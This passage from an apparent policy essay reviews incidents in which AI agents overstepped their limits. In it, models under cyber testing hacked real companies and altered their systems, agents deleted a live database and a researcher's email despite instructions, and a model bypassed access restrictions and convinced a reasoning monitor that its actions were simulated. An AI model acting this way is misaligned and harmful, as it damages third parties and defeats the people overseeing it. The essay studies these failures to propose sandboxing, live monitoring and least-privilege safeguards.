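Meta had a similar accident with Irregular. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 was assigned to hack a fictitious company but instead broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model also changed the company's internal systems. Meta attributed the model's internet access to a wrong setting by Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as replying that this was exactly the issue Anthropic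 had already disclosed, and that it involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack.

OpenAI disclosed another case at Irregular in August, again involving a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who described a misunderstanding on both sides. The test environments had internet access for realism, and the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular has since said it fixed the problems and is developing standards for safe testing.

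Limiting access to a short list of trusted partners can prevent accidents, but it can also concentrate them. Few companies have the skill to test a model's hacking ability, so competing developers hire the same ones. A single fault in one such company's set-up affected models from three developers. A thousand small users working independently would make more mistakes, but those mistakes would be unlikely to have the same cause or happen at the same time.

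### Agents in ordinary use

AI agents also cause accidents outside testing, without anyone asking for an attack. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live business database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing without permission. The customer was authorized to use the agent. Digitalis cites the case as an example of the disruption an AI system can cause when it disregards instructions.

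Care and expertise don't rule out such mistakes either. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email after testing it. The agent lost an earlier instruction to check with her before acting and began deleting her messages. People Managing People's *The part of AI alignment that belongs to people leaders* concludes that an agent can lose an instruction without detecting or reporting the loss. The same fault would do more damage in a company's records system than in a personal inbox.

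The developers' own staff have had milder accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

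Vetting for bad intent would not have excluded the Replit customer, Yue, Anthropic's staff, Irregular or AISI, who were all honest and easy to identify. Restricting the newest models would not have prevented the Replit and OpenClaw accidents either, because both involved widely available agents. While it lasts, such a restriction might prevent a similar accident with a more capable agent, but only because customers couldn't get the agent.

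### Admission rules that could help

Developers could admit users partly on their ability to contain an agent, which would address both the chance of an accident and the harm it does. The testing record that Anthropic's Red Team tier requires would not be enough, because Irregular and AISI test models professionally. A useful test would examine the applicant's set-up. For example, the applicant could show that its test environment is sealed, that an alarm sounds if an agent tries to leave, and that staff can shut everything down within minutes.

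In August, Anthropic went some way towards this by asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

| Practice | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Run tests in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and verify this before each evaluation | The open connection at Irregular |
| Have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs | Weak points that the staff have overlooked |
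| Confirm that each task has a solution | Agents that look for a way outside the scope |
| State which targets and actions the exercise allows | Opus 4.7's assumption that a real company was part of the exercise |
| Monitor reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves its scope | Months of delay in noticing |

The wording of the prompt matters too. Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a setting is wrong and the model can get online, the first sentence still applies, but the second is false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds there as staged.

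These practices apply to testers, not to customers of models with safeguards, such as Fable 5. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing companion rules for partners that use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. Those partners include the banks and operators in the example, whose accidents could do the most damage.

As with misaligned agents, limiting what the model can access would probably reduce harm from accidents at these partners more than any test of their staff. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, recommends giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. Suppose such limits cut the damage from an accident at a bank from $5 million to $500,000. Expected harm among the banks and operators would fall from $500,000 a day to $50,000. That saves $450,000 a day, more than four times what excluding the public saves,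 and the limits would work just as well if the model were sold to the public.

Tight limits have drawbacks. A bank that lets an agent work only on a copy of its software must check and transfer each change itself, and a firm that tests clients' defences needs access to real systems. Tests without internet access may also understate what a model can do with it. Anthropic therefore allows exceptions for unreleased models if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. AISI still allows internet access, but staff must justify it each time, and AISI now holds that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves (UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026)).

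Monitoring rules need to specify what the monitor watches. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the incidents. At AISI, network traffic exposed the agent.

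To find accidents after the fact, a developer also needs records. Anthropic discovered its four incidents only because it could search old transcripts, eventually about 481 million of them. For customers exempt from data retention, a developer could at least make access conditional on live monitoring and prompt reporting of accidents.
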